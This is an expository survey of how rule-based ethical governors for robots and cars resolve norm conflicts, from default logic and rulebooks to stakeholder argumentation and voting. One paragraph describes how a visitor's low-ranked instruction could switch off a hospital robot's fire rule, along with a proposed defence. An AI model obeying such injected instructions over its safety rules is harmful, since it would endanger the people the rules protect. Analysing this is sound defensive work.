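|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on robots in the lift | Yes | No | Yes, by the blood rule | No |
| Blood rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the fire rule | No |
| Fire rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the fire rule is binding, so the scenario is stable and the robot stays out. None of the other seven possible scenarios is stable. The ban also requires the robot to stay out, but it is not binding because the stronger blood rule defeats it, even though the fire rule defeats the blood rule in turn. The governor therefore gives the alarm as its only reason, and when the alarm stops, the robot takes the lift.

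Without the alarm and without a ranking between the ban and the blood rule, there are two stable scenarios, one containing only the ban and the other only the blood rule. Horty's example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans by default are not, the rules support either conclusion about Nixon. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) traces the problem to the order in which a program applies default rules, and notes that some logics avoid it by fixing that order explicitly.

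Horty describes three responses to such a conflict. A governor could pick one outcome arbitrarily, which he considers sensible. The robot would then act, though two identical robots might behave differently at the same lift. The governor could instead treat everything required by at least one outcome as obligatory, so that the robot ought both to take the lift and to stay out of it. That describes the dilemma accurately but doesn't settle it. The most popular response is to accept only what holds in every outcome. The governor then reaches no conclusion about the lift, and the robot does whatever its builder specified for actions that no rule covers.

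Accepting whatever holds in every outcome can also mean accepting too much. In another of Horty's examples, your brother tells you that your father is leaving his fortune to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister tells you that your mother's fortune goes to her and your father's to you. You inherit a fortune in both outcomes, but your siblings contradict each other and both could be wrong, so putting a deposit on a yacht would be risky. A governor would face the same problem if one database recorded that a patient had consented in writing but not by phone, and another recorded the reverse.

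### Rules about priority

The hospital could instead write the maxims into the governor as rules. Horty's logic allows this because a rule's conclusion can be a statement about which of two other rules is stronger. The builder adds three rules:

- By default, the ban is stronger than the blood rule, because it is later.
- By default, the blood rule is stronger than the ban, because it is more specific.
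- By default, the rule about specificity is stronger than the rule about date.

The only stable scenario contains the blood rule, the rule about specificity and the rule that puts specificity first, so the robot takes the lift. The governor can show why the blood rule prevailed. If the board's minutes mention a spill, the builder can add a stronger rule that reverses the result. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the same logic to reinforcement learning agents.

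One rule can also disable another without contradicting it. In Horty's example, a captain orders an action, a major forbids it, and a colonel orders that everyone ignore the major. The major's order no longer counts as triggered, so the captain's order stands despite being the weakest of the three. Some philosophers treat ignoring a reason as lowering its priority below a threshold. On that view, the captain's order would also drop below the threshold, because it ranks below the major's.

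A weak rule can switch off a strong one in this logic, which creates a security problem. If the hospital's governor accepted visitors' instructions as low-ranking rules, a visitor could tell it to ignore the fire rule. Horty tentatively suggests that a builder protect the strong rule by adding to its conclusion a statement that the rule remains in force. The visitor's instruction would then contradict a stronger rule, which would override it.

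### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

In Horty's logic, the robot either takes the lift or doesn't. A car also needs a measure of how badly it would break each rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that takes a possible outcome, including the movements of everyone nearby, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time the car spends above it. For a collision with a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their body.

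A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order, which may leave some rules unranked against each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. No outcome is forbidden outright, so the car can still use the rulebook to compare its options when all of them are bad. In one example, an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses the line.

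Suppose instead that an obstacle blocks the lane and the car has time to choose a path. It can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or longer path. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest, and the preference for short paths ranks lowest. The rules about clearance and staying in lane rank between these two, and neither outranks the other. Every way past the obstacle beats stopping, and the short crossing beats the long one. But the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against either crossing, because squeezing past breaks the clearance rule and crossing breaks the lane rule.

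Censi and colleagues think this gap usefully leaves the manufacturer free to rank the two rules. In their planning experiments, the car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane when lane-keeping ranked higher. That freedom seems harmless when the choice is between clearance and lane position, but less so if the unranked rules determine who gets hurt.

In another of their experiments, a single ranking changes what the car does. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approach at 1 metre per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs nearly 13 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranks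 avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way.

The car therefore accepts a faster impact to avoid being at fault. That choice might suit a manufacturer's lawyers but not the people in either vehicle. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices, and that national or global regulation should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate.

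Their production code had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. The groups make the ranking manageable because nobody has to compare all 19,900 pairs of rules.

### Strict ranking or weights

When every rule has its own rank, a rulebook compares outcomes on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. The aircraft with failed brakes compared its routes in much the same way. The main alternative is to multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results.

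Suppose a car must choose between two paths. The rule against injuring people ranks above the rule against driving over a solid line. The weights are 1,000 per expected injury and 1 per second over the line.

| Path | Injury risk | Seconds over the line | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 30 | 1 + 30 = 31 |
| B | 0.0011 | 0 | 1.1 + 0 = 1.1 |

Strict ranking picks path A, and the weighted sum picks path B.

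Under strict ranking, a difference of one injury in 10,000 trips outweighs any amount of driving over the line. Two estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal, so the lower rules would hardly ever affect the car's choice. The planner's estimates are also unlikely to be accurate to one part in 10,000, so a measurement error could easily determine whether the car chooses A or B.

The weighted sum avoids these problems, but it requires deciding how many seconds over the line are as bad as one injury. At these weights, path B would still win if its injury risk were 3%, which is thirty times the risk on path A. Few people would accept that risk to keep a car on its side of a line. Path A would win in the original example only if the weight on injury exceeded 300,000. The result therefore shows only that B is better if an injury is as bad as 1,000 seconds over the line, and a builder should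 check whether anyone believes that.

One compromise is to count only violations above a threshold. In Censi and colleagues' overtaking experiment, the clearance violation is zero once the car is far enough from the obstacle, so the car can consider the lower-ranked rules. A builder could treat injury risks below 0.002 the same way. Both paths would tie on safety, and B would win because it stays off the line. Somebody must still set the threshold, and a path with a risk just above it would lose to one with a risk just below it, even if the second path spent much longer over the line.

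Another compromise combines the two methods. Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums only among rules of equal rank, so no amount of passenger comfort can outweigh safety. Answer set programming with weak constraints does the same with its levels and weights. This works well if rules are comparable within a rank but not across ranks. It works poorly for injury and driving over a solid line, because most people would accept some tiny increase in the risk of injury to avoid driving over the line for long enough.

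### Conflicts when outcomes are uncertain

The car had to choose between two paths with known risks, but a robot that shares a home with people has to plan many steps ahead without knowing what they will do. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, developed a method for this and tried it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot.

The robot has a model of its environment called a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each result of each action. Its norms are formulas in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". At every step, the robot may suspend any norm by paying a cost equal to the norm's weight. Costs count for slightly less the later they occur:

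total cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

Here γ is 0.99, so a violation one step later counts 1% less. The software looks for the plan with the lowest expected penalty. Conflicting duties don't cause a contradiction, as they do in standard deontic logic, because the robot compares the penalties of plans instead of deriving what it ought to do.

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the robot up to four norms:

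| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people who are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In the first of four scenarios, the robot has only the duty to clean. It can't always comply, because a person keeps making messes and its battery runs down. It suspends the duty now and then to recharge, since a flat battery would end its cleaning for good.

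In the second, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. It cleans the other room in the meantime if the person makes a mess there.

The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which would injure the person if they entered the room. The person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

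In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and will probably still be talking when it arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 100, because the discounted penalties of 1 per step sum to 1/(1 − 0.99). The total of 103.96 is less than the penalty of 200 for damage, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

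This result depends on the discount rate, which looks like a technical setting. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass forever would cost 200 and the interruption nearly 4 more, so the robot would vacuum the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting later violations is debatable. But without discounting, any permanent violation would have infinite cost, and the robot could not compare two of them.

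The scenarios are a proof of concept with hand-picked weights, and the robot's choices seem reasonable given those weights. The method assumes that the robot knows all the probabilities, which is rarely true outside a simulation. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 16 combinations at each step, and 20 norms in more than a million. The method could not handle the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues expect a car to need unless something first selected the few relevant ones.

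### Ranking the values behind the rules

Both weights and ranks raise the question of why one rule should prevail over another. Courts often answer by appealing to the values the rules serve. Lomfeld, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Reasonable Machines*, developed a scheme of such values by comparing legislation, judgments and textbooks in mostly Western legal systems.

It has two axes. One runs from freedom, which concerns the individual, to security, which concerns the community. The other runs from utility to equality. Each of the four basic values covers two principles that are more concrete.

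| Basic value | Principles |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Will (free choice), responsibility |
| Security | Stability, reliance (social trust) |
| Utility | Efficiency, gain |
| Equality | Fairness, equity |

Lomfeld reads a legal rule as a preference between principles that holds under certain conditions. For example, if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed, protecting health takes priority over freedom of movement. The scheme doesn't assign weights to the principles or rank them overall, so freedom can prevail in one kind of case and security in another.

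Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, encoded the scheme in higher-order logic and tested it on property disputes over animals. In *Pierson v. Post*, decided in New York in 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court ruled for Pierson. The encoding reaches the same judgment as follows:

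1. The fox was roaming free and was nobody's pet, so the case concerns the taking of a wild animal.
2. In such cases, stability on one side outweighs will on the other. Legal certainty about who owns the animal therefore matters more than somebody's wish to own it.
3. Post chased the fox, so he intended to possess it. A ruling for him would promote will.
4. Pierson caught the fox, so he possessed it. A ruling for him would promote stability.
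5. The court must rule for one of them, and stability outweighs will, so it should rule for Pierson.

Isabelle's automatic provers found a proof from these premises without human help, and Nitpick confirmed that the premises were consistent.

The team then built a case for Post. His side argues that a fox with a professional hunter's hounds close behind it is not roaming free, so the rule about wild animals doesn't apply. It adds a rule that in hunting cases the hunter's efficiency and will together outweigh stability. The dissenting opinion in the original case gives this rule some support, since foxes raid farms and the public benefits when hunters kill them. With these premises, the provers proved in about 20 seconds that the court should rule for Post.

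The logic therefore shows that the dispute depends on whether a hunted fox roams free and whether to accept a special rule for hunters, but it doesn't decide who should get the fox. This helps a judge or regulator, who can argue about those two points. A governor would need a judge or regulator to settle both points first.

Benzmüller and colleagues' proof reconstructs a known judgment, because its preference for stability over will comes from the majority's reasoning in *Pierson v. Post*. They also revised their definition of "promotes" many times while testing it on these animal cases. They therefore overstate their results when they describe the work as successfully predicting the outcomes of cases. To test prediction, they would have to fix the rules and definitions first and then apply them to unseen judgments.

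The encoding also simplifies Lomfeld's scheme by representing each principle as a pair of basic values, so stability and efficiency both become the pair of security and utility. This affects Post's argument, which needs to contrast the efficiency of hunting with the stability of possession. The encoding can distinguish them only by which party each one favours. Benzmüller and colleagues say that a third axis would separate the two principles.

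A second case shows why the preferences need conditions. In *Conti v. ASPCA*, a parrot called Chester escaped from an animal charity, and a man named Conti caught him. Under the rule for wild animals, Conti would have won because he had possession. But Chester was a pet, and for domestic animals the encoding reverses the preference, so the owner's reliance on the property and responsibility for the animal outweigh the finder's possession. The provers therefore derived a ruling for the charity.

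The rules in the encoding are not defeasible. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that realistic cases need a way to handle contradictions and overruling, and they planned to add conditionals that allow exceptions. Horty's priorities could partly meet this need, and Lomfeld's values could supply the reasons for those priorities.

### A statute that ranks interests

Germany's legislature has fixed part of a ranking itself. In 2021 it added Section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must consider the importance of the interests at stake and give protecting human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger a human life, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

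In Censi and colleagues' terms, this is an incomplete rulebook with one rule firmly at the top. Under it, a car should hit a parked van rather than kill a cyclist, and the cyclist's age is irrelevant. But the section doesn't rank the interests below life, so a manufacturer has to decide how a broken leg compares with a dead dog or a burning shop. It also doesn't specify whether the number of people at risk matters. The ban on using personal characteristics doesn't clearly stop a car from choosing to endanger one person rather than three, nor does it require that choice.

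The section also has no rule for probability. On a strict reading of "highest priority", a one-in-a-billion risk to somebody's life outweighs the certain destruction of a house, which is the same problem as with the choice of path A. On a looser reading, a large enough loss of property can outweigh a small enough risk to life, but the statute doesn't specify how much property offsets a given risk, so somebody has to choose.

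Section 1e covers less urgent conflicts. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe, and propose possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry beside a solid line would stop and suggest crossing the line. In an emergency there is no time to ask the supervisor, so the manufacturer has to settle the remaining priorities before the car is on the road.

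## Combining norms from different moral and legal traditions

A priority order or a rulebook settles a conflict between norms only if the people it binds accept the authority of whoever ranked them. Germany's legislature can put human life above property for every car on German roads. Nobody has the same authority over a family, a manufacturer and a church, so a governor that combines norms from all three needs another way to resolve conflicts between them.

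### One case under three moral tests

A builder can start by running several moral tests on the same case. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built a software library for this called HERA, described in *The HERA approach to morally competent robots*. The library represents each action the robot could take and the chain of consequences it would cause. It expresses each ethical principle as a logical formula and checks whether the formula is true of the action. The principles include utilitarianism, double effect and one inspired by the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

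Suppose a rehabilitation robot has a patient who doesn't want to exercise. The robot can skip the session, run the normal session, or make him work harder by falsely telling him that skipping will delay his discharge. A designer scores the consequences as follows.

| Option | Recovery | Pain | False belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the session | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the normal session | +6 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
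| Lie, then run a harder session | +10 | −3 | −1 | +6 |

Under a consequentialist test, the robot chooses the action with the highest total, so it lies. A deontological test checks each action against rules, regardless of the results. If the rules forbid hurting or deceiving a patient, the robot has to skip the session.

The double-effect test allows the normal session. The pain is a side effect, since the exercise would strengthen the patient's leg just as well without it, and the recovery outweighs the pain. The test rules out the lie because it would use a harm, the patient's false belief, to make the patient work harder. On a strict reading, the test also rules out skipping the session, because skipping it aims at no good result.

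Each test approves only one option, and each approves a different one. But part of the disagreement comes from the designer's choices. If the false belief scored −4 instead of −1, the lie would total +3, and the consequentialist test would pick the normal session. If the deontological code had no rule about pain, it would allow the normal session too. A designer who finds two traditions in conflict should therefore check whether small changes like these remove the conflict.

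Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for equipping a robot with several moral principles. A plan that satisfies several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people. If the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a human. Designers can also create robots with different personalities by giving them different moral views.

The chance to ask a human is probably the most useful of these for a governor, because disagreement between tests flags some hard cases that a single test would settle without warning. Here, the robot could call a therapist, but comparing verdicts doesn't determine what it should do if the therapist doesn't answer.

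### A religious code

Religious codes contain rules, exceptions and definitions, so a coder can encode them in much the same way as a statute. They differ in where the obligations come from. Under divine command theory, an act is obligatory if and only if God commands it. If Cp means that God commands p, a builder can add this to a deontic logic as an axiom:

Cp ↔ Op

Under this axiom, good consequences can't create a duty and a vote can't cancel one, unless a command refers to consequences or votes. The axiom doesn't specify the commands, so someone has to supply them as premises, and people who accept the axiom disagree about what they are.

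Much of a religious code's content can also lie in its definitions. Many Orthodox Jewish authorities forbid doctors to disconnect a dying patient's ventilator but allow them to withhold new treatment. Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 similarly forbids doctors to stop continuous treatment but, under certain conditions, allows them not to renew treatment given in separate rounds. The committee behind the act proposed ventilators with timers, so that each timed period would count as a separate round.

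A hospital's governor could represent this as a prohibition on stopping continuous treatment and a constitutive norm that ventilation on a timer counts as periodic treatment. Under a consequentialist test, letting the timer run out would score the same as switching the machine off, because the patient dies either way. A builder might therefore leave out the constitutive norm as a technicality, but the governor would then forbid letting the timer run out, which the code allows.

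### The teenager and the smart home

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a design that takes norms from several stakeholders, each with its own normative system, and tries to bring them to an agreement. It rejects both majority voting and any fixed rule that the law always prevails over the manufacturer or the user.

In one example, a house with cameras and air sensors detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Marijuana possession is illegal in that jurisdiction. The house can do nothing, alert only the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The norms and observations produce five arguments.

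| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour. The house should tell parents about bad behaviour, and once they know, it should not tell the police. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, and the house should report illegal behaviour to the police. | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it. | Good to customers, privacy |
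| D | Teenager | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not count as illegal. | None |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational. | None |

The software arranges these arguments in an argumentation framework, a graph that shows which arguments attack which. A and B attack each other because their conclusions are incompatible, and so do B and C. D attacks B's inference from smoking to illegality. E attacks D's claim that the purpose is medical.

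A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The software looks for acceptable sets that aren't contained in larger acceptable ones. Nothing attacks E, so E belongs in all of them, which rules out D. B can then defend itself against A and C, which gives the set {B, E}. A and C don't attack each other, and both can defend themselves against B, which gives {A, C, E}. The house calls the police under the first set but not the second.

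### Comparing sets of values

Liao and colleagues choose between the two sets by comparing the values behind them. They assume this order, from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health. The set that favours calling the police has the values V₁ = {legality, health}. The other has V₂ = {responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health}.

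They try two ways of extending the order from single values to sets:

- **Democratic:** V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if, for every value in V₂, some value in V₁ ranks at least as high.
- **Elitist:** V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₂ contains some value that every value in V₁ ranks at least as high as.

On the democratic comparison, legality ranks above everything in V₂, so V₁ is at least as good as V₂ but not the reverse. V₁ therefore wins, and the house calls the police. On the elitist comparison, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ because V₂ contains health and both values in V₁ rank at least as high as health. But V₁ contains health too, and every value in V₂ ranks at least that high, so V₂ is also at least as good as V₁ and the two tie.

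The names "democratic" and "elitist" are misleading because neither method counts people. When no two values share a rank, the democratic method compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist method compares only the lowest. The democratic method results in a call to the police even though two of the three stakeholders oppose it. Liao and colleagues leave the number and importance of stakeholders for future work.

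The elitist result also depends on which values the parents list behind their rule. If they had left out health, the lowest value in V₂ would be "good to customers", which ranks above health, and the house would not call the police. The parents could therefore avoid the police call by claiming not to value the teenager's health.

Legality ranks first only because Liao and colleagues assumed it does. If responsibility ranked above it, the democratic method would select the set against calling the police. With legality at the top, any set that includes it beats any set that doesn't, so in practice the law overrides the family and the manufacturer whenever they disagree with it. This is close to the fixed ranking of stakeholders that Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

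Liao and colleagues suggest that certification authorities could supply the order of values, or that users could set their own in low-risk systems. If a smart home counts as low-risk, the family could rank legality last, and the system would not report the marijuana to the police. Liao and colleagues recognise that stakeholders may need a second round of argument to settle the order itself. They also see a risk of unfairness if one stakeholder submits its norms after seeing everyone else's.

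The conflict may also depend on how a coder encoded the law. Many legal systems ban possession without requiring a household to report it. If the coder encodes only the ban, argument B disappears, {A, C, E} is the only set left, and the house alerts the parents. A mistake in translating a statute into code can therefore look like a conflict between traditions.

### A procedure in four stages

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), the longer journal version, drops the ranking of values because there may be no agreement on one. The software instead works in stages and can stop at the first stage where no conflicting duties remain. It can act as a governor by blocking the actions it doesn't recommend.

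They use the example of a smart speaker in Norway that overhears a threat to many lives. The stakeholders supply these norms:

- **Law:** The device should comply with the law, and companies that do business in Norway must comply with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.
- **Household:** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and a device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it.
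- **Manufacturer:** A device that detects such a danger should collect data without explicit permission. A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The stakeholders also share a list of which duties conflict. On it, protecting privacy conflicts with reporting the threat, collecting data without permission, and complying with the law.

| Stage | What the software does | Acceptable outcomes for the speaker |
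|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers each stakeholder's norms separately | Law: comply with the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission. |
| 2 | Adds attacks between different stakeholders' arguments | Either collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Builds new arguments from several stakeholders' norms | Either comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect data without permission and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
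| 4 | Applies rules about which stakeholder prevails | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat |

The third stage can help because one stakeholder may have a fact or definition that another's rule needs. Here, the manufacturer's statement that it does business in Norway activates the law's rule about the GDPR, but the new argument makes the problem worse by producing three outcomes instead of two. In a variant from Liao and colleagues, the law permits Norwegian businesses not to protect privacy, instead of imposing the GDPR duty. A permission counts as an exception to conflicting duties, so the third stage then produces a single outcome, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

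In the original example, the fourth stage resolves the conflict with three rules. If the device collects data, the law prevails over the manufacturer. If there is a grave threat, the law prevails over the household; otherwise, the household prevails over the law. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and write that where they come from depends on the field of use.

The fourth stage therefore still needs a ranking, but the ranking depends on the circumstances. This is an improvement, because people who would never agree that the law should always override a household might agree that it should when many lives are at risk. The stakeholders may argue about whether a situation is a threat, since the answer determines who prevails. The software settles that question before it applies the ranking, so no stakeholder can use the ranking to decide whether it ranks first.

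The final recommendation has the speaker obey a data protection law but not protect privacy. This can make sense in practice, odd as it looks, because the GDPR allows some uses of personal data without consent to save a life. But the encoding treats "comply with the GDPR" and "protect privacy" as labels with no content beyond the list of conflicts, so the software could not have detected a missing or wrongly added conflict.

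If a conflict remains after the fourth stage, Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy could leave the agent free to choose, or pass on the duties from some outcomes that don't conflict. The first option would leave the agent ungoverned in the hardest cases. Jiminy can also run out of time, because the number of candidate outcomes may grow exponentially from one stage to the next. For a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues propose starting with the first stage and improving the answer until the deadline.

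In the extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues argue against asking stakeholders to settle all these cases before a device goes on sale, because its stakeholders can change during its lifetime. If a family sells the house, for example, the new owners' norms can replace the old ones without anyone having to renegotiate the rest. The software can also show which stakeholder supported each decision.

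Jiminy's explanations become circular when two arguments attack each other. In the smart home, the explanation is that Jiminy accepted B because it rejected A and C, and rejected A and C because it accepted B. The same explanation in reverse would justify not calling the police. The order of values decided the outcome, so an accurate explanation to the family has to state that order and who chose it.

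The stakeholders also can't take part while the machine decides. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes of a learning agent that decisions may have to happen too fast for people to send in their views, so software has to represent them. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, acknowledge that stakeholders have no control over how Jiminy uses their norms. As future research, they propose a version in which a program argues each stakeholder's case, chooses its own strategy, and can concede a point or withdraw a claim. The existing examples are worked out on paper and haven't been tried in a real home.

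### Voting

Liao and colleagues reject majority voting, although it is simple, gives each voter equal weight, and doesn't require ranking values. But majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether the smart home should call the police. They all agree that it should if and only if the smoking is illegal and the house has a duty to report illegal behaviour.

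| | Is the smoking illegal? | Is there a duty to report? | Should the house call the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The governor therefore calls the police if it takes votes on the two conditions and works out the conclusion from the results, but not if it takes a vote only on the conclusion.

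The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. On connected questions like these, no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it must also work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, give all judges equal influence, and treat all propositions alike.

A builder can avoid this by treating some propositions differently from others, for instance by taking votes only on the conditions. This suits a governor because the conditions also supply the reasons for its decision. But whoever divides the question into conditions has some control over the answer, and in this case two of the three judges would object to the result.

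Somebody must also decide who gets a vote, and that choice can change the result without changing the reasons for or against calling the police. In the smart home, the family and the manufacturer outvote the law by two to one. If the parents and the teenager vote separately, the count is three to one. If the legislature and the police also vote separately, it is three to two, and a third public body would produce a tie.

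### Weighing theories by credence

Another approach treats the disagreement as uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. A builder assigns each theory a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores under all the theories, each multiplied by that theory's credence. The governor picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the smart speaker must either stay silent or report what it heard. The builder has credence 0.6 in a theory that puts privacy first and 0.4 in one that puts public safety first.

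| Option | Privacy theory (0.6) | Safety theory (0.4) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Report | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The speaker stays silent. If all the safety theory's scores are multiplied by ten, reporting scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the speaker reports. Any multiplier above 1.5 would change the governor's decision in this way, even though the safety theory taken by itself still recommends the same actions as before.

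The method therefore needs a way to convert one theory's scores into the other's, and neither theory provides one. The builder could rescale every theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The speaker would then always stay silent, even if it had overheard a plan to bomb a train and the privacy at stake was trivial, because rescaling gives a theory the same influence over a case whether the stakes under that theory are minor or life and death.

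An absolute prohibition creates a different problem. If breaking it scores minus infinity, any credence above zero blocks the action. A builder with credence 0.001 in a code that bans all lying would have to build a governor that never allows a lie, whatever the other codes allow. If the builder gives the prohibition a large finite score instead, it is no longer absolute, so the governor misrepresents the code.

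The governor could avoid these comparisons by following only the theory with the highest credence, but then the other 40% would have no effect on its decisions. Someone must also choose whose credence to use, since a family, a manufacturer and a government may have different levels of confidence in the same theory. If a builder averages them, somebody still has to decide how much weight each gets.

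### Keeping only the shared rules

The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with different religions and philosophies could support the same basic political principles for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. He was writing about the institutions of a constitutional democracy, but a builder can use the idea by limiting a governor to rules that all its stakeholders accept, even if for different reasons. The experts who read the care robot's rule on medical data, for example, gave different reasons for it.

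Enforcing only the norms that all the traditions share avoids imposing a norm on people who reject it, and it needs no votes, weights or credences. But it leaves the governor with no rule for many of the cases that matter most. In the earlier case of the dying patient on a ventilator, many Catholic theologians allow doctors to withdraw treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits, many secular hospitals withdraw treatment at the patient's request, and many Orthodox Jewish authorities forbid disconnecting the ventilator. All three groups would ban killing patients against their will, but they share no rule about disconnecting the ventilator.

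Limiting the governor to shared rules favours whoever prefers its default action. Where no shared rule applies, the governor does whatever its builder chose as the default. If the default is to do nothing, the ventilator stays on, which is the outcome the strictest tradition wanted.

Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, try to preserve more than the strict overlap between stakeholders' rules. Their method corrects one stakeholder's rules by adding exceptions that another raises. In their example, a police robot in a supermarket detects a child smoking where it is forbidden. One stakeholder's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity, and another's is to call the parents if a child is responsible. The stakeholders agree that the robot should not call both.

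The algorithm treats the more specific rule as an exception, so the robot calls the parents if a child is responsible for illegal activity and the police if an adult is. Each rule in the combined set must be a stakeholder's rule or a weaker form of one, and the set must keep at least part of every stakeholder's rules. If the original rules are consistent, the algorithm keeps them all.

Ozaki and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a common ground in a reasonable amount of time if no rule follows from the others, the rules do not form a loop, and each clash has an exception that would resolve it. If any condition fails, a common ground may not exist. For instance, suppose one stakeholder wants the robot to call the police about all illegal activity and another wants it to call the parents instead. Neither rule is more specific than the other, so there is nothing to turn into an exception.

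The method treats all stakeholders as equals, but it favors those who write narrow rules. A stakeholder who wanted the police to deal with the child could submit a rule about illegal activity by children in supermarkets. That rule would be the most specific of the three, so the algorithm would add the exception to the parents' rule. Specifying the supermarket is a legitimate distinction if the location matters morally, but the algorithm has no way to determine whether it does.

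### Preferences in different countries

If the stakeholders share few rules, a builder might look for agreement among the public. The best-known attempt to measure public opinion about machine ethics is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and participants chose which of two accidents should happen. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

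Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between three broad groups of countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the group that included many East Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in the group that included much of Latin America. This last group also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

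The differences between countries are differences of degree, and the respondents were internet volunteers, many of them young, educated men. The data are good evidence that people's answers vary between countries, but they don't show what a representative sample in each country would choose. The scenarios also described each victim and each result with certainty, whereas a car in a real emergency could not identify victims or predict results with certainty.

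Ozaki and colleagues mention a proposal to learn people's moral preferences and use them to vote on what an autonomous system should do. A governor built that way might steer a car toward the older of two pedestrians because most of the people it learned from would spare the younger one. That would break the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. The ban could be wrong, but those preferences don't show that it is.

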